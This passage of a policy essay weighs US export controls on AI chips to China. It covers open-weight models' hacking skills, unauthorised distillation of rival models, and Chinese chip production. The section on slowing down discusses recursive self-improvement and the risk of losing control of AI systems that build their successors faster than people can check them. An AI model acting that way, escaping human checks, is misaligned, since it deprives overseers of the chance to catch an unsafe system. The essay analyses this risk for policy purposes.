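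Open-weight models have also become much better at hacking. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of its Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on one hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, but the previous version had scored 33%. The precaution was worth taking, but it removed only about a sixth of the new model's gain. Moonshot published the weights in November 2026, and restricting chips later cannot withdraw them.

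Training controls could still affect the next model. Many of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies, and if these companies have less compute, their freely downloadable models will take longer to gain each new ability. If the Chinese lag, now three to six months, grows to nine, defenders get three to six more months to repair software before attackers have a free model that can find the flaws. This is probably the best safety argument for export controls on China, though officials rarely use it. It fails to the extent that American and European companies release open-weight models that are just as good.

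The delay also runs out as training gets cheaper. In an older report, CNAS estimated a thousandfold fall in cost over five years. At that rate, the $390 million run in the earlier example would cost $390,000 five years later, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

A record of which models attackers use, and how old those models are, would help settle this. If most attacks use models that have been public for a year or more, delaying new ones by a few months will make little difference to crime, but if attackers switch to each new open-weight model within weeks of its release, a delay protects people for about as long as it lasts. Agencies that investigate attacks are well placed to collect this information. For now, the National Cyber Security Centre's most practical finding is that good ordinary security, which requires no controls on compute, would have prevented nearly all the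 attacks it saw.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, training one model on another's outputs, offers another way around chip controls because it saves so much compute. A developer sends many questions to a strong model, collects the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. These answers are often much better training material than ordinary internet text because they come from a model that someone has already trained to answer well. Companies routinely distil their own models to make cheaper versions.

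The dispute concerns companies that copy a competitor's model without permission by asking it questions. The copying uses American compute, since the competitor's model runs on its owner's chips each time it answers. Export controls don't apply because only text crosses the border. The owner can try to identify customers who ask unusually many questions, limit their accounts and check who they are. American developers have been tightening such measures, which are closer to a bank's fraud controls than to anything BIS does.

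Distillation works only when a better model already exists and can be queried, so a developer that depends on it to catch up will tend to stay behind the leaders. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much of Chinese AI progress comes from distillation. The share would be large if the best Chinese models stopped improving soon after American companies blocked suspicious accounts. If they hardly slowed, the case for treating distillation as a major loophole would be much weaker.

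### Slowing down without losing the lead

The main argument for restricting China's compute to reduce the risk of loss of control is indirect. It starts from recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to help build the next generation of AI. Developers already use AI to write code and tune chips. Rhodium Group says "full" self-improvement, in which models build their successors with no human help, is not yet possible but may be getting close. If it happened, people might have very little time to notice that a system was unsafe before it produced a more capable one.

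Many who worry about this want developers to slow down at that stage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next, along with outside testing and giving government the power to block risky training. Amodei opposes a general pause. The obvious objection is that China wouldn't wait. Anthropic and others who want tight controls reply, in Rhodium Group's summary, that the United States can slow down only if China does too, and that denying China chips is the way to make that happen.

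A developer with a nine-month lead could wait 90 days three times before a rival that never waited caught up. With a three-month lead, it could wait only once. On this view, each month the controls add to the lead gives American developers another month to work on safety. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* also argues for a longer lead to allow more time to manage risks, and adds that it would give the United States more leverage in international negotiations.

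The argument depends on the United States using its lead to slow down. Export controls don't require any American company to do so, and Amodei's proposals aren't law. The official aim in the 2025 AI Action Plan was to win a race, and a government with that aim has no obvious reason to slow down once it is safely ahead. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a belief among strategic planners that the first country to reach artificial general intelligence will begin a "hundred-year dynasty", and anyone who believed that would use the extra time to go faster.

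One could also accept the argument for pacing but question whether stricter controls must come first. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* points out that the United States already has about ten times China's compute and that this advantage is growing, and argues that it can therefore adopt safety rules without losing its lead. If so, American developers could start slowing down now, rather than risk never doing so because they always want a slightly larger lead first.

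Controls may also reduce the risk more directly, by limiting how many sites could produce a dangerous system. Whether they do depends on how much compute such a system takes to train. Horinger can already carry out a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the controls came too late if systems become uncontrollable at about that size. If the danger begins at 10^28 FLOP, the controls still prevent most Chinese sites from training such a system, but they don't prevent American sites from doing so.

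According to Rhodium Group, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, regards recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal course of AI development and therefore thinks a lead of a few months would never be decisive. Nvidia stands to lose billions from strict controls and Anthropic stands to gain from weaker competitors, so neither company's position is much evidence by itself.

Developers could help show who is closer to the truth about self-improvement by publishing how much AI speeds up their own research and whether each generation of models takes less time to build than the last. If the intervals keep shrinking, a lead of a few months could grow into a very large one. If progress stays limited by something AI can't speed up, such as the time experiments take on scarce chips, Huang's view looks more accurate. It is easier to check whether the lead gets used for safety, by looking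 at whether, by the end of 2027, American developers have delayed an important model that they could have built sooner.

### Whether controls make the race worse

Opponents of the controls think they give China's government and companies a reason to build their own chips, and that the United States would then be unable to slow China at all. They also think the controls make cooperation on dangerous AI less likely. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, which sees no winners in the AI race, describes two years of steady measures under President Biden meant to undermine China's ability to make advanced chips and cut its firms off from AI hardware. A government in China's position would almost certainly conclude that it should stop depending on American suppliers.

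Huang's version is mainly about dependence. He argues that tighter controls would speed China towards self-reliance, while continued sales would keep it on American compute. Chinese statements support the first claim better than the second. Wei Shaojun, vice-chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, said in January 2026 that even if China imported Nvidia chips, its determination to innovate independently would "remain unwavering", and that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". If Wei means it, China would use American chips to become self-reliant, so selling more wouldn't keep it dependent for long.

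China's Commerce Ministry gave economic reasons when it objected to the new rental rule on 17 November 2026. It said the rule interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies and disrupted global supply chains, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run *Global Times*. In Tao's account, the ministry didn't discuss whether the rule makes AI safer or more dangerous.

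Xiang Ligang, a Chinese telecoms analyst Tao interviewed, thought the gap between the best Chinese and American models "could persist for quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much, but expected China to do at least as well as the United States at making practical AI cheap. Ma Jihua, another Chinese analyst Tao interviewed, said a long halt in H200 shipments could speed up the move to domestic chips for running existing models. Both could easily be right, in which case the controls slow China at the frontier while building Huawei's business.

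Chip production is a partial measure of China's progress toward self-reliance. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. The 2026 total is equivalent to 880,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million H100-equivalents. The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar share using deliberately generous assumptions about Huawei's factories, and calculated that even a hundredfold increase in chip production by 2027 would leave Huawei below half of Nvidia's output.

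Huawei's main difficulty is getting enough high-bandwidth memory. AI chips need stacks of this memory right beside the processor to supply data fast enough, and Chinese manufacturers have only begun to mass-produce it. Without foreign memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. Its processors are also behind, because Chinese factories can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fit only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030.

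The controls haven't produced a Chinese rival to Nvidia so far, and the limits on chip-making equipment and memory seem to be a large part of the reason. Huang treats the controls as one policy, but they affect Huawei in different ways. A ban on selling finished chips gives Huawei customers, while a ban on selling the equipment and memory makes it harder for Huawei to supply them. The United States could relax the ban on chips and keep the one on equipment and memory.

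The warning about self-reliance could still prove right, because much of the effect would come later. Huawei's shortage of usable memory relative to Nvidia should shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories expand. Nobody can observe how quickly those factories would have expanded if China had been free to buy American chips. China already wanted to make its own chips before October 2022, and it has recently discouraged its companies from buying American ones even when Washington allowed it.

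It is less clear whether controls also make cooperation harder. China has taken part in the summits throughout, but neither it nor the United States has accepted any limit on training. A Chinese offer to limit dangerous training in exchange for chips would clearly support the leverage argument. If China refused to discuss shared limits until the controls ended, critics would have much stronger grounds for blaming the controls.

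Chinese industry's self-reliance should be easier to judge in 2027. Epoch AI thinks Huawei will have used up its stockpile of foreign processors and memory by the end of 2026. Much of Huawei's growth so far came from those parts. If its output still grows faster than Nvidia's without them, Huang's warning will deserve more weight than it does on the record so far.
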